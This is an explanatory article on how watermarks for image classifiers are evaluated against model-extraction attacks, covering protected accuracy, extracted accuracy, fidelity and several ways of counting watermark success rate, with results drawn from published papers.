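# How watermarks for image classifiers are evaluated against model extraction: extracted ("embedded") accuracy, watermark success rate and protected accuracy

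## Model extraction, ownership watermarks and the models that are measured

Model extraction means training a copy of a machine-learning model on the original's answers to queries. The attacker does not need the model's internals or its training data, only the access that any paying customer has. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, put the cost of a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service at as little as $30. An ownership watermark can give the owner evidence of copying but does not prevent it. The owner trains the classifier to give unusual answers to a set of secret inputs. If somebody else's classifier later gives the same unusual answers, the owner has grounds to say that it was copied. This only works if the owner can query the suspected copy. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, point out that a watermark cannot stop a thief from stealing a model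 for private use.

Researchers judge these watermarks mainly by three numbers: the accuracy of the owner's marked classifier (protected accuracy), the accuracy of the stolen copy (extracted accuracy, or E-Acc in tables), and the share of secret inputs on which a model shows the mark (watermark success rate, or WSR). To interpret these numbers, readers need to know which model each was measured on and how the stolen copy was made.

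### What a classifier returns

An image classifier sorts images into a fixed list of classes. For each image, it computes one probability per class, and the probabilities add up to 1. Given a photograph of a cat, a ten-class model might assign 0.90 to "cat", 0.07 to "dog" and the remaining 0.03 across the other eight classes. The service can return all the probabilities, which are called soft labels, or only the most probable class, which is called a hard label.

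Soft labels give someone copying a model more to learn from, because they include the probabilities of the other classes, such as 0.07 for "dog" when the picture shows a cat. How much this helps seems to depend on the task. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, found hard labels sufficient for an accurate copy on the two datasets they attacked. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, found a clearer difference. Their copies of a ten-class model reached 86.87% accuracy with soft labels and 82.01% with hard ones, and on a 200-class task the figures were 48.46% and 36.39%. An owner could therefore hinder thieves by withholding the probabilities, but Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, note that any such restriction also makes the service less useful to honest customers.

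### How a thief copies a model

A basic extraction attack has four steps.

1. The attacker collects unlabelled images, for example from a public dataset, or generates them.
2. The attacker submits the images to the protected model, meaning the owner's classifier as customers reach it, with the watermark in place.
3. The attacker stores each image together with the answer it received.
4. The attacker picks a network architecture and trains a fresh network on the stored pairs.

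Write $F$ for the protected model, $F_s$ for the stolen copy and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the submitted images. The last step looks for the copy that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(F_s(x_i),\, F(x_i)\big),$$

where $L$ is a loss function, a measure of how far the copy's answer lies from the recorded one. The protected model's answers stand where human-made labels would stand in ordinary training. The sum runs only over images that the attacker submitted, so nothing in it directly constrains what the copy does elsewhere.

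The accuracy of an extracted copy depends heavily on which images the attacker uses as queries. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEA-Defender*, attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with four pools of query images. The original classifier had an accuracy of 81.82%. Queries from CIFAR-10 itself gave a copy with 81.70%, two other collections gave 76.29% and 73.93%, and Caltech-256 gave only 22.51%. Papers differ in which images they let the attacker use, which limits how far their results can be compared. Mei and colleagues mostly allow images from the protected model's own training set, while Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, allow only images from other public datasets in their main tests.

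The training step in model extraction comes from knowledge distillation, an earlier technique introduced by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. In distillation, a student network, usually the smaller of the two, learns from the soft labels of a teacher network with the owner's permission. Lv and colleagues describe distillation as the basis of most extraction methods and use Hinton's procedure as one of their attacks. Orekondy and colleagues treat it as the special case of extraction in which the copyist already knows the teacher and its data.

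Legitimate student models often learn from the true labels as well as from the teacher, and this may weaken a watermark. When Mei and colleagues distilled their marked CIFAR-10 model in this way, the student showed the mark on 73.87% of the secret inputs, against 99.87% for a stolen copy trained on soft labels alone. They attribute the drop to the true labels. This is plausible, but they did not test the effect of the labels separately. The student also had a different, more compact architecture, and in their extraction tests a change of architecture alone could reduce the watermark success rate by almost 20 percentage points.

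### The trigger set

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used a known vulnerability, the backdoor, as a watermark. A backdoored network is deliberately trained to give wrong labels to chosen inputs and work normally otherwise. In their definition, $f(x)$ is the correct label of an input $x$. The owner picks a trigger set $T$ and assigns every input in it a label $T_L(x)$ that differs from $f(x)$. A model carries the backdoor if it disagrees with $f$ on at most a small share of the inputs outside $T$, and with $T_L$ on at most a small share of the inputs inside it.

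In the scheme of Lv and colleagues, for example, the owner of a CIFAR-10 classifier splices a picture of a car and a picture of an aeroplane into one image by a fixed secret method and labels the result "bird". The owner trains the model on these composites together with the ordinary images. The trained model still classifies cars and aeroplanes correctly, but it classifies the composites as birds. The owner also trains on car-and-aeroplane images spliced by other methods, each labelled "car" or "aeroplane", so that an outsider who tries spliced images will probably not discover the watermark.

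Suppose a competitor later offers a suspiciously similar service. The owner submits composites to it, as any customer could, and counts how often it answers "bird". Lv and colleagues use at least 1,000 composites for this count. But the owner could have simply searched for images that the competitor's model happens to misclassify. To guard against this, Adi and colleagues have the owner make a cryptographic commitment to the trigger set, a sealed record that reveals nothing about the triggers and that the owner cannot alter afterwards.

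### Three models, and what to measure on each

Evaluating such a watermark requires the protected model, the stolen copy and an independent model, which is a classifier trained for the same task without the protected model or its watermark. Some papers call the protected model the target or victim, the stolen copy a surrogate, substitute or student, and the independent model benign or clean.

The percentages below are those of Mei and colleagues for CIFAR-10, with a stolen copy trained on soft labels.

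| Model | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Share of triggers given the watermark's label |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Protected accuracy (89.54%) | WSR after marking: did the mark take? (100%) |
| Stolen copy | Extracted accuracy (86.87%) | WSR after theft: did the mark survive? (99.87%) |
| Independent model | Baseline for the cost of the watermark (90.05%) | WSR without theft: the false-alarm level (0.32%) |

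Some papers report a fourth measure, fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the stolen copy and the protected model give the same label.

The middle row separates good schemes from bad. Mei and colleagues also tested an older method, listed in their tables as Content, which did just as well on the protected model, with 89.32% accuracy and a WSR of 100%, but had a WSR of only 1.20% on the stolen copy. They found that all the methods they compared reached 100% on the protected model, and concluded that watermarking a model is in itself relatively easy. The bottom row guards against a different mistake, a trigger set that any competent classifier would label the same way the owner does.

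### Why extraction is the hard test

A thief who wants a good copy queries the protected model with the kind of images it is meant to classify. The triggers are secret and unusual, so the queries normally include none of them. The training sum above then has no term for a trigger, so the copy can match the protected model on every submitted image without learning the watermark.

Jia and colleagues work this through on a model small enough to check by hand. The inputs are two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and the task is to answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The owner adds a watermark: whenever $x_2 = -1$, a value that never occurs in normal use, the model should also answer 1. With $R(z)$ standing for the larger of $z$ and 0, the protected model computes

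$$R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1$$

and answers 1 when the result is positive. For ordinary inputs the expression reduces to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is the task. At $x_2 = -1$ it reduces to $x_1$, which is positive, so the mark works. A thief who queries only with ordinary inputs ends up with roughly $0.96x_1 + 1.08R(x_2) - 1$. That is almost the same rule on the task. But at $x_2 = -1$ its value is at most $-0.04$, so the copy answers 0 and the watermark has gone, although the thief never looked for it.

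Real networks behave similarly. Jia and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, using a white square in the corner as the trigger, and recorded which of its 32 hidden neurons became active. Images with the trigger activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones, as if the network contained a second, smaller model for the watermark. Training a copy on ordinary queries does little to make it reproduce that second part.

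In a more recent experiment, extraction removed a watermark that had survived further training. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, mainly study a different family of classifiers but include ordinary neural networks for reference. They marked a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 50 synthetic geometric patterns, each labelled with a randomly drawn digit. The protected network gave the assigned label for all 50. They then tested two attacks using a separate set of digit images. An attacker who had the network's weights and continued training on those images left all 50 matches intact. An attacker who could only query the network, and who trained a new one on the hard labels, got a copy that agreed with the original on 98.51% of inputs but gave the assigned label for an average of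 only 5.0 of the 50 patterns, which is what random guessing among ten digits would give. The copy's accuracy was less than one percentage point below the original's.

A watermark can survive extraction only if the copy learns it from the model's answers to ordinary images. According to Xu and colleagues, a model trained to label car-and-aeroplane composites "bird" also tends to assign a slightly higher "bird" probability to normal images that resemble the composites, and a copy can pick up that tendency without being trained on any composites. Most of these shifts are too small to change the top class, which suggests that a watermark will often survive less well when the thief sees only that class (hard labels).

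Mei and colleagues also ran a data-free attack, in which a generator network produced the 20 million query images. The Content watermark, which had almost vanished from the copy extracted with ordinary images, appeared on 84.80% of triggers in the data-free copy. Perhaps the generated images differ enough from real photographs to reach the region where the triggers lie. Whatever the reason, a WSR is hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced the copy.

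### The attacks and datasets by name

Xu and colleagues tested five watermarks, including one of their own, against ten attacks on each of four datasets. They built the attacks from two methods of choosing queries. KnockoffNet (K-Net in some tables), from Orekondy and colleagues, queries with natural images; in this version the attacker draws 50,000 at random from a public dataset. JBDA-TR, which Xu and colleagues take from Juuti and colleagues, starts with fewer natural images (10,000 here) and adds synthetic ones, made by slightly altering earlier queries, until the total reaches 50,000.

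Synthetic queries of this kind are meant to probe the boundaries where the protected model switches from one class to another. *D-ADD* (2025) attributes the much lower accuracy of the resulting copies to this. In Xu and colleagues' results, the size of the accuracy gap depends on the dataset. When the attacks copy the model that MEA-Defender protects, the plain KnockoffNet copy reaches 88.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.82% for the plain JBDA-TR copy. On a harder task with 200 kinds of bird, the accuracies are 74.08% and 62.50%.

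Attackers also differ in what they know. A naive attacker knows of no defence and trains directly on the answers. An adaptive attacker knows what type of defence is in use and tries to get round it. An oracle attacker knows the defence in full, and in the tests of Xu and colleagues even holds examples of the model's original answers beside the altered ones that customers receive. Their tables contain five adaptive variants:

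- S4L trains the copy with an extra learning task that needs no labels from the protected model.
- Smoothing averages the answers to several altered versions of each image.
- D-DAE uses trained networks to detect a defence and restore the original answers.
- p-Bayes, the Partial Bayes Attack of Tang and colleagues, estimates the original answer statistically from the altered one.
- Top-1 discards the probabilities and trains on hard labels only.

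The ten attacks are KnockoffNet in naive form and with all five variants, and JBDA-TR in naive form and with D-DAE, p-Bayes and Top-1. Several of these variants were designed to counter defences that distort a model's answers, not specifically to counter watermarks.

The four datasets are CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) and CUB-200 (200 bird species). Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% of the time on CUB-200, so the same accuracy means quite different things on the two. The attacker's natural images come from Tiny-ImageNet for the CIFAR models and from the larger ImageNet for the other two.

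In the main comparison, the stolen copy always has the same architecture as the protected model. A real thief would often have to guess the architecture, so the comparison may slightly overstate how well the watermarks survive extraction. When Lv and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 model into a network with the same architecture, the WSR was 76.20%. When they copied it into AlexNet, the WSR was 71.65%.

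## Protected accuracy and extracted accuracy

Protected accuracy and extracted accuracy come from the same test, run on two different models. The evaluator takes a clean test set, meaning ordinary labelled images that contain no triggers and played no part in training. Each model classifies every image, and the evaluator counts how often its most probable class is the correct one. Write $t_1, \dots, t_m$ for the test images, $y_j$ for the correct label of $t_j$, and $\mathrm{top}\,F(t)$ for the class that a model $F$ ranks highest. With $F$ as the protected model and $F_s$ as the stolen copy,

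$$\text{protected accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{top}\,F(t_j) = y_j\big],$$

$$\text{extracted accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{top}\,F_s(t_j) = y_j\big],$$

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{top}\,F_s(t_j) = \mathrm{top}\,F(t_j)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is not.

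The two accuracies do not determine fidelity, because fidelity is calculated without the correct labels. Suppose the protected model is right on 90 of 100 images and the copy on 87. Fidelity is 97% if the copy repeats all ten of the protected model's mistakes and adds three of its own, but 77% if the two models never err on the same image.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the original model makes mistakes, because a faithful copy should repeat the mistakes that an accurate copy should correct. An attacker who wants a free substitute for a paid service needs accuracy, while one who wants to use the copy to prepare further attacks, such as finding images that fool the original, needs fidelity. *RADEP* (2025) uses both measures to judge whether an extraction succeeded.

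A copy can have high fidelity and still lack the watermark. The MNIST copy made by Poursiami and colleagues agreed almost completely with the original but had lost the watermark, because fidelity describes agreement only on the kind of images used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues call a copy "functionally equivalent" only if it agrees with the original on every possible input. Such a copy would reproduce the watermark, but they prove that making one can take an impractical number of queries. Their proof uses networks that respond only to a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, which an attacker may have to search for almost exhaustively. A secret trigger set is hard to copy for much the same reason.

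### What E-Acc stands for

Xu and colleagues define E-Acc as extracted accuracy. Expanding it as "embedded accuracy" is ambiguous because researchers also speak of embedding a watermark in a model. The term could then refer to protected accuracy, which is the accuracy of the owner's watermarked model.

Confusing protected accuracy with extracted accuracy can reverse the meaning of a result. For Neural Honeytrace, their own watermark, Xu and colleagues report a protected accuracy of 80.13% and an average E-Acc of 38.70% on the bird dataset CUB-200. The second figure is the average accuracy of the stolen copies. A reader who took E-Acc to mean accuracy after embedding would wrongly conclude that the watermark had ruined the owner's model. Other papers have no special name for extracted accuracy. Mei and colleagues label the column for their stolen models "ACC", and Lv and colleagues use "Accuracy"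 twice in one table, once for the marked model and once for the copy.

The terms in the Neural Honeytrace tables seem to come from ModelGuard, the 2024 defence by Tang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues reuse its four datasets, its network architectures and most of its attacks. ModelGuard changes the probabilities that the service returns so that a copy trained on them performs worse, but it does not watermark the model. The owner looks for changes that mislead a copyist as much as possible, under two main conditions: the most probable class must stay the same, and the total change must stay within a budget.

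Tang and colleagues measure that change as $\ell_1$ distortion, the sum of the absolute changes across all classes. If the model's original output is 0.90 "cat", 0.07 "dog" and 0.03 for everything else, and the service returns 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03, the distortion is 0.38 + 0.38 = 0.76, though "cat" is still the top class. The largest possible distortion is 2, when all the probability moves to classes that previously had none.

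Their tables end with four summary figures for each defence. The figures below are for Caltech-256, and the extraction accuracy and fidelity come from whichever attack did best.

| Defence | Protected accuracy | Maximum extraction accuracy | Maximum fidelity | Maximum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.67% | 83.00% | 87.94% | 0.00 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 84.16% | 82.78% | 87.89% | 2.00 |
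| Top-1 (hard labels only) | 85.67% | 75.81% | 78.39% | 1.99 |
| ModelGuard-S | 85.67% | 75.17% | 79.05% | 1.00 |

ModelGuard-S, the stronger of two variants, groups similar answers and returns one representative for each group. It does better than the Top-1 defence on extraction accuracy and worse on fidelity, by less than one percentage point in each case. In their main comparison tables, Xu and colleagues keep protected accuracy and extraction accuracy, add the watermark success rate and leave out distortion. They report fidelity only in a separate test against an oracle attacker.

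### When a low extracted accuracy is a goal

Xu and colleagues print a downward arrow beside E-Acc, meaning that lower is better. For a defence like ModelGuard this is obviously right, since a bad copy is what the defence is for. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, another defence of this kind, write the aim out as a formula. With $F_0$ for the owner's original model, $F$ for the version that customers reach and $U$ for a measure of agreement between two models, the owner maximises

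$$U(F_0, F) - \lambda\, U(F_s, F_0).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions for honest customers, measured on data like the owner's. The second penalises successful copying, measured on the attacker's queries, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Training a typical backdoor watermark involves no such penalty. In the general form that Xu and colleagues give, the owner minimises

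$$L\big(F(x), y\big) + \alpha\, L\big(F(x_T), y_T\big),$$

where $x$ is an ordinary image with label $y$, $x_T$ is a trigger with the watermark's label $y_T$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the mark. A perfect copy that carried the mark would be a complete success for this owner.

The downward arrow therefore makes sense only if the watermark is also meant to make the copy less accurate. That is a reasonable goal, because a less accurate copy is a weaker competitor and a thief may not bother to sell it. But it is a separate benefit from proof of ownership, and a table that rewards both can make a defence that lowers the copy's accuracy look like a better watermark. *DAWN* (Szyller, 2019) aims to deter theft differently, by making it likely that the owner can prove it afterwards. It gives wrong answers to a small share of queries, under 0.5% in the example given, and later uses those queries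 as triggers.

Mei and colleagues treat extracted accuracy as a control. They note that the copies they compare have similar accuracies, so they concentrate on the watermark success rates. This seems the better use of extracted accuracy when testing whether a watermark survives. If one copy classifies 80% of images correctly and another 40%, the two have learned very different amounts from the protected model, and any difference in their watermark success rates is hard to attribute to the watermarking method alone.

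### Each accuracy needs a baseline

A protected accuracy of 80% could be excellent or terrible, depending on what the model scored before the owner marked it. Similarly, an extracted accuracy of 60% might reflect the watermark, a weak attack or a difficult dataset. Two comparisons separate these possibilities. Write $A$ for accuracy on the clean test set and $F_{0,s}$ for a copy stolen from the unmarked model $F_0$ by the same attack. Then

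$$\text{cost to customers} = A(F_0) - A(F),$$

$$\text{damage to the copy} = A(F_{0,s}) - A(F_s).$$

Tang and colleagues report both baselines in a column headed "None". On CUB-200, their unprotected model scored 82.19% and the best copy of it 71.28%. ModelGuard-S left protected accuracy unchanged and lowered the best copy's accuracy to 55.56%, a drop of 15.72 points. On CIFAR-10, the best copy's accuracy fell by only 2.50 points, from 87.86% to 85.36%. Tang and colleagues explain that with so few classes, a thief can extract the model well from hard labels alone, and a defence that must leave the top class unchanged cannot alter those labels.

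Watermark papers often report how much accuracy customers lose. The CIFAR-10 model of Mei and colleagues lost about half a point. *ComMark* (2025), a watermark built from compressed images, lowered accuracy by 1.53 points on traffic signs, 1.67 on CIFAR-10, 1.03 on CIFAR-100 and 0.58 on faces. Drops of this size can matter more than they appear to when the model is already very accurate. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the Adaptive Misinformation defence reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.70% to 92.42%, a drop of 1.28 points that means about a fifth more errors.

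Small drops in accuracy can also be partly due to chance. Cheng and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, and the accuracy of their undefended model varied with a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 on CIFAR-100. If other set-ups vary as much, a half-point drop measured once is very weak evidence of a real loss in accuracy.

A baseline should also differ from the protected model only in the defence. Cheng and colleagues report that their defended CIFAR-100 model was more accurate than the undefended one, at 78.15% against 76.71%. But the undefended model was a single network, while the defended service averaged the answers of three networks trained by distillation. The researchers credit the improvement to this combination. Three undefended networks combined in the same way might have been more accurate still, in which case the defence lowered accuracy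 and the comparison doesn't show it.

The main tables of Xu and colleagues don't give the accuracy of an unmarked model or of copies stolen from one. Borrowing these figures from Tang and colleagues can mislead, even though their set-up is very similar. On CUB-200, Tang and colleagues report that the plain JBDA-TR attack produced a copy with 28.48% accuracy from an undefended model, while Xu and colleagues report 62.50% for the same attack on a model protected by MEA-Defender. The difference is probably due to the number of natural images used to start the attack, 1,000 for Tang and colleagues and 10,000 for Xu and colleagues, rather than to the watermark.

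The tables still allow a rough estimate. Under the plain KnockoffNet attack on CUB-200, copies of the models carrying the other four watermarks scored between 73.33% and 74.08%. A copy of an unmarked model would probably have scored about 74% too, since four different methods are unlikely to have all changed the copy's accuracy by the same large amount. The copy of the Neural Honeytrace model scored 42.61%, about 31 points lower, which is too large a gap to come from error in that estimate. The loss of accuracy for customers is less certain. Three of the other marked models had protected accuracies between 82.40% and 82.67%, against 80.13% for Neural Honeytrace, which suggests a loss of at least two points on this dataset.

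### What an unchanged top class can hide

ModelGuard is designed not to change the most probable class, so its protected accuracy necessarily equals the baseline. Tang and colleagues therefore also report the distortion of the probabilities, which customers often use. For example, a hospital might send every image with a confidence below 0.8 to a human. If the service returned 0.99 for every image, its accuracy would be unchanged but the human would see none of them.

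The Top-1 defence left protected accuracy exactly at the baseline on all four datasets, although it can greatly change the returned probabilities. It returns hard labels, which amounts to reporting a probability of 1 for the top class. If the model's real probability for that class was $p$, the top class gains $1 - p$ and the other classes together lose $1 - p$, so the distortion is $2(1 - p)$. Tang and colleagues report a maximum distortion of 1.80 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to $p = 0.10$, and of 1.98 on CIFAR-100, which corresponds to $p = 0.01$. With 10 and 100 classes, this means that for at least one query on each dataset the model's probabilities were spread essentially evenly over all the classes, and the service presented one class as certain. These are the worst cases among the attacker's queries. A confident answer changes much less, and the 0.90 "cat" has a distortion of 0.20.

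Tang and colleagues also tested how this affects a practical use of the probabilities, out-of-distribution detection, which is the task of recognising images unlike those the model was built for. A simple detector treats an image as unfamiliar if the model's highest probability is low. They mixed images from each model's own dataset with unfamiliar ones, using photographs of textures for two models and traffic signs for the other two. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

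With the Top-1 defence, the score for detecting unfamiliar images was always 0.5, because every answer carries the same confidence. ModelGuard-S kept the score at 0.8 or above for distortion budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases at 0.7 or above until the budget reached 1.5. Protected accuracy was the same throughout, so an owner could not have learned from it that customers could no longer detect unfamiliar images.

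A single accuracy figure also averages over the classes. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a one-point drop could be one point in every class or ten points in one of them. A watermark that shifts predictions for cars and aeroplanes slightly towards "bird" might well cause most of its errors in those two classes, which would matter to an owner whose customers mostly photograph cars.

### Queries that the test set does not contain

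Some schemes, such as Adaptive Misinformation, alter answers mainly where the model is unsure. If the top probability is above a threshold, the customer receives the real answer. If it is below, the service substitutes the output of a second network trained to be wrong. Tang and colleagues set thresholds from 0.25 on Caltech-256 to 0.7 on CIFAR-10 so that protected accuracy would not drop significantly, and it fell by between 0.81 and 1.51 points. The maximum distortion was between 1.88 and 2.00, so some answers changed almost completely.

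If a scheme changes the top class on a share $q$ of the test images, protected accuracy can fall by at most $q$. Adaptive Misinformation deliberately replaces low-confidence answers with wrong ones. Test images normally come from the same collection as the training images, so the model is confident about most of them, and both $q$ and the drop in accuracy are small. But someone who photographs birds at dusk may get low-confidence answers for most of their pictures, and the service would replace those answers with wrong ones. For DAWN, Szyller reports an accuracy loss of 0.03% to 0.5%. Other customers should see a similar rate, since Xu and colleagues describe the altered queries as randomly chosen.

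*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes answering unfamiliar queries with misinformation as a way to degrade the attacker's copy while keeping performance high for benign users. Performance stays high for benign users only if they rarely send unfamiliar images. The defence also assumes that attackers do send such images, which Cheng and colleagues dispute. They argue that modern models learn from large and varied public data and that an attacker may have similar data, so queries become an unreliable way to tell attackers from benign users. If benign users do send unfamiliar images and Cheng and colleagues are right, the defence penalises some benign users and misses attackers who have similar data.

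Neural Honeytrace, which alters the service's answers without retraining the model, weakens its mark where the model's confidence is 0.95 or more. Its CIFAR-100 results suggest that this preserves the answers to familiar test images much better than the answers to unfamiliar ones. Protected accuracy was 73.10%, higher than for three of the four other watermarks. When an attacker used the plain KnockoffNet attack with Tiny-ImageNet images, the copy reached only 46.97% accuracy, compared with 65.17% to 66.69% for copies of the other marked models. With CIFAR-100 queries instead, the Neural Honeytrace copy reached 66.85%. Familiar queries produce better copies even without a watermark, so the weaker mark doesn't explain all of that improvement. But the gap between Neural Honeytrace and the other watermarks on the same Tiny-ImageNet images suggests that its answers to unfamiliar images lose substantial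 information.

An honest customer who submitted those pictures would receive the same altered answers. Accuracy cannot fully measure this harm, because an unfamiliar picture may belong to none of the model's 100 classes and so have no correct label. The customer would rely on the model's low confidence to recognise such a picture. Measuring the harm would require both protected accuracy and either a distortion figure or a detection test on unfamiliar images, like those of Tang and colleagues.

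## Watermark success rate and what an independent model scores

The watermark success rate (WSR) is an accuracy score on the owner's triggers, with the watermark's labels in place of the correct ones. Write $T$ for the trigger set, $|T|$ for the number of triggers in it and $T_L(x)$ for the label that the owner assigned to the trigger $x$. For any model $G$,

$$\text{WSR}(G) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{top}\,G(x) = T_L(x)\big].$$

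A high rate for a stolen copy is evidence of theft only if innocent models score much lower.

A measured WSR is also an estimate. If the owner draws the triggers at random from everything the secret method can produce, its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/|T|}$, where $p$ is the true rate. For a true rate of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 triggers, the minimum that Lv and colleagues use, and 6.9 points with the 50 patterns that Poursiami and colleagues use. With 50 triggers, a five-point difference between two watermarks could easily be due to chance.

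### One copy, several success rates

Researchers use "watermark success rate" for several different quantities. Lv and colleagues use the plain formula. Jia and colleagues start from the same formula for their watermark, EWE, but in their results tables they subtract the rate at which an unmarked model gives the watermark's label. Their 18.74% for a stolen CIFAR-10 model is therefore a difference between two rates. Lv and colleagues compare that figure with an unadjusted 71.05% for their own watermark, MEA-Defender. The mismatch probably matters little here, because independent models rarely give EWE's watermark label.

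Xu and colleagues use a stricter criterion, counting a trigger as a success only if the copy assigns it the watermark's label and unprotected models assign it a different one.

In DAWN, the service deliberately answers some queries with a label different from the protected model's prediction, and these queries become the triggers. Szyller counts how often the suspected copy repeats the altered labels. Each customer has a separate trigger set, so the owner can also identify whose queries trained the copy.

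This invented example shows how much these counts can differ. A ten-class model has 100 triggers, all assigned the label "bird" by the watermark. A stolen copy classifies 60 of them as "bird". An unmarked model classifies 12 as "bird", including 10 of the copy's 60. For the DAWN count, suppose the 100 inputs were altered queries, 80 from the thief and 20 from other customers, and the copy classifies 56 of the thief's 80 and 4 of the other 20 as "bird".

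| Way of counting | Calculation | WSR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain formula (Lv and colleagues) | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Unmarked model's rate subtracted (tables of Jia and colleagues) | 60 − 12 | 48% |
| Only triggers that the unmarked model labels differently (Xu and colleagues) | 60 − 10 | 50% |
| Only the thief's own altered queries (DAWN) | 56 of 80 | 70% |

All four rows describe the same copy. If each row came from a different paper, a reader might well conclude that one watermark had survived much better than another.

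Under Xu and colleagues' count, the WSR in this example cannot exceed 88%, because 12 triggers are excluded. Adding more unmarked models can lower the score further. Suppose a second one labels 8 triggers "bird" that the first labelled differently, and the copy labels 7 of those "bird" too. If a match with either model disqualifies a trigger, the WSR falls from 50% to 43% although the copy has not changed. Any unmarked model used for this screening also scores 0% automatically, so the evaluator needs a separate independent model to measure how often models that were not copied from the marked one show the mark.

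DAWN requires the altered label to differ from the protected model's own answer, which removes most accidental matches. Some remain because, when the protected model is wrong, the altered label may be the correct one, and an accurate independent model would then give it too. This is more likely than with a random label because DAWN shuffles the probabilities of the model's top-ranked classes, which often include the correct one.

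The choice of queries to count can matter even more. When Xu and colleagues compare DAWN with other watermarks, they assume that attackers send half of all queries. DAWN's highest WSR in thirty tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB-200 is then 49.78%. The likely reason is that the trigger set includes altered answers to other customers, which were not used to train the copy. If so, 49.78% is close to a perfect score on the attacker's own queries, and it isn't comparable with the same WSR for a watermark whose triggers are the same for everyone.

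### Correcting for guessing

A copy that has learned nothing about the watermark will still match some of its labels by luck. Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, adjust for this. With $A$ for the plain WSR and $c$ for the number of classes, the corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{A - 1/c}{1 - 1/c},\; 0\right).$$

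The formula assumes that the copy has learned the watermark's label for a share $k$ of the triggers and guesses uniformly among the $c$ classes on the rest. The copy then matches a share $A = k + (1-k)/c$ of the labels, and solving for $k$ gives the fraction above. The maximum replaces negative results with zero.

With ten classes, a WSR of 19% becomes (0.19 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 10%. Out of 100 triggers, the copy has learned 10 and guesses on the other 90, getting 9 of those right. The invented copy above, with a plain WSR of 60%, has a corrected score of 55.6%. With 100 classes, lucky guesses add much less to the score, and 19% becomes 18.2%.

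Yang and colleagues needed the correction because they compared different kinds of watermark. Some stored a string of bits in the network's weights, and a guess at a bit is right half the time. Others used labelled triggers. A raw score of 55% becomes 10% after correction for bits, but 50% for labels from ten classes. The correction also makes a result look smaller. After distillation of a model for handwritten digits, their own watermark had a corrected score of 0.23, which corresponds to a plain WSR of about 31%.

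Replacing negative results with zero can distort averages, so it is safer to average first and correct afterwards. The copies made by Poursiami and colleagues matched 5.0 of 50 labels on average, so the corrected average is zero. But if an evaluator corrected each copy separately, those with six or seven matches would get positive scores, those with three or four would get zero, and the average would be above zero.

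### Why 1/c can be the wrong chance level

A trained classifier systematically predicts some classes more often than others, even on strange images. This does not matter if the owner draws the labels at random from all the classes, as Yang and colleagues did for their random images, because even a model that always answers "frog" will match about one label in ten. But when every trigger has the same label, an independent model's score depends entirely on how often it predicts that label for the triggers. If the label is "bird", a model that calls every strange image "frog" scores 0%, and one that calls them all "bird" scores 100%.

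Jia and colleagues regard $1/c$ as a cautious upper limit, because they choose a target class that the triggers do not resemble, and they often observed much lower rates. This limit may not hold for other watermarks. Luan, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested independent models on four watermarks and three datasets in *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*. The watermarks were EWE, MEA-Defender, a margin-based watermark that uses randomly assigned labels, and MAT, which selects its triggers and labels by a fixed rule. The figures below are the average WSR of these independent models.

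| Watermark | MNIST (10 classes) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 0.41% | 0.52% | 2.87% |
| Margin-based | 0.38% | 0.64% | 4.62% |
| MEA-Defender | 0.85% | 1.40% | 3.86% |
| MAT | 32.74% | 45.40% | 35.29% |
| Uniform guessing, $1/c$ | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

The uniform-guessing rate is a poor estimate of an independent model's watermark success rate in every column. On the two ten-class datasets, it is many times too high for three of the watermarks and far too low for MAT. On ImageNet, it is too low for all four.

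The low rates on the ten-class datasets are expected if each trigger is an ordinary image with a randomly drawn wrong label, because an accurate model will usually predict the right label instead. A model with 90% accuracy whose errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would predict the assigned wrong label on about 1.1% of such triggers.

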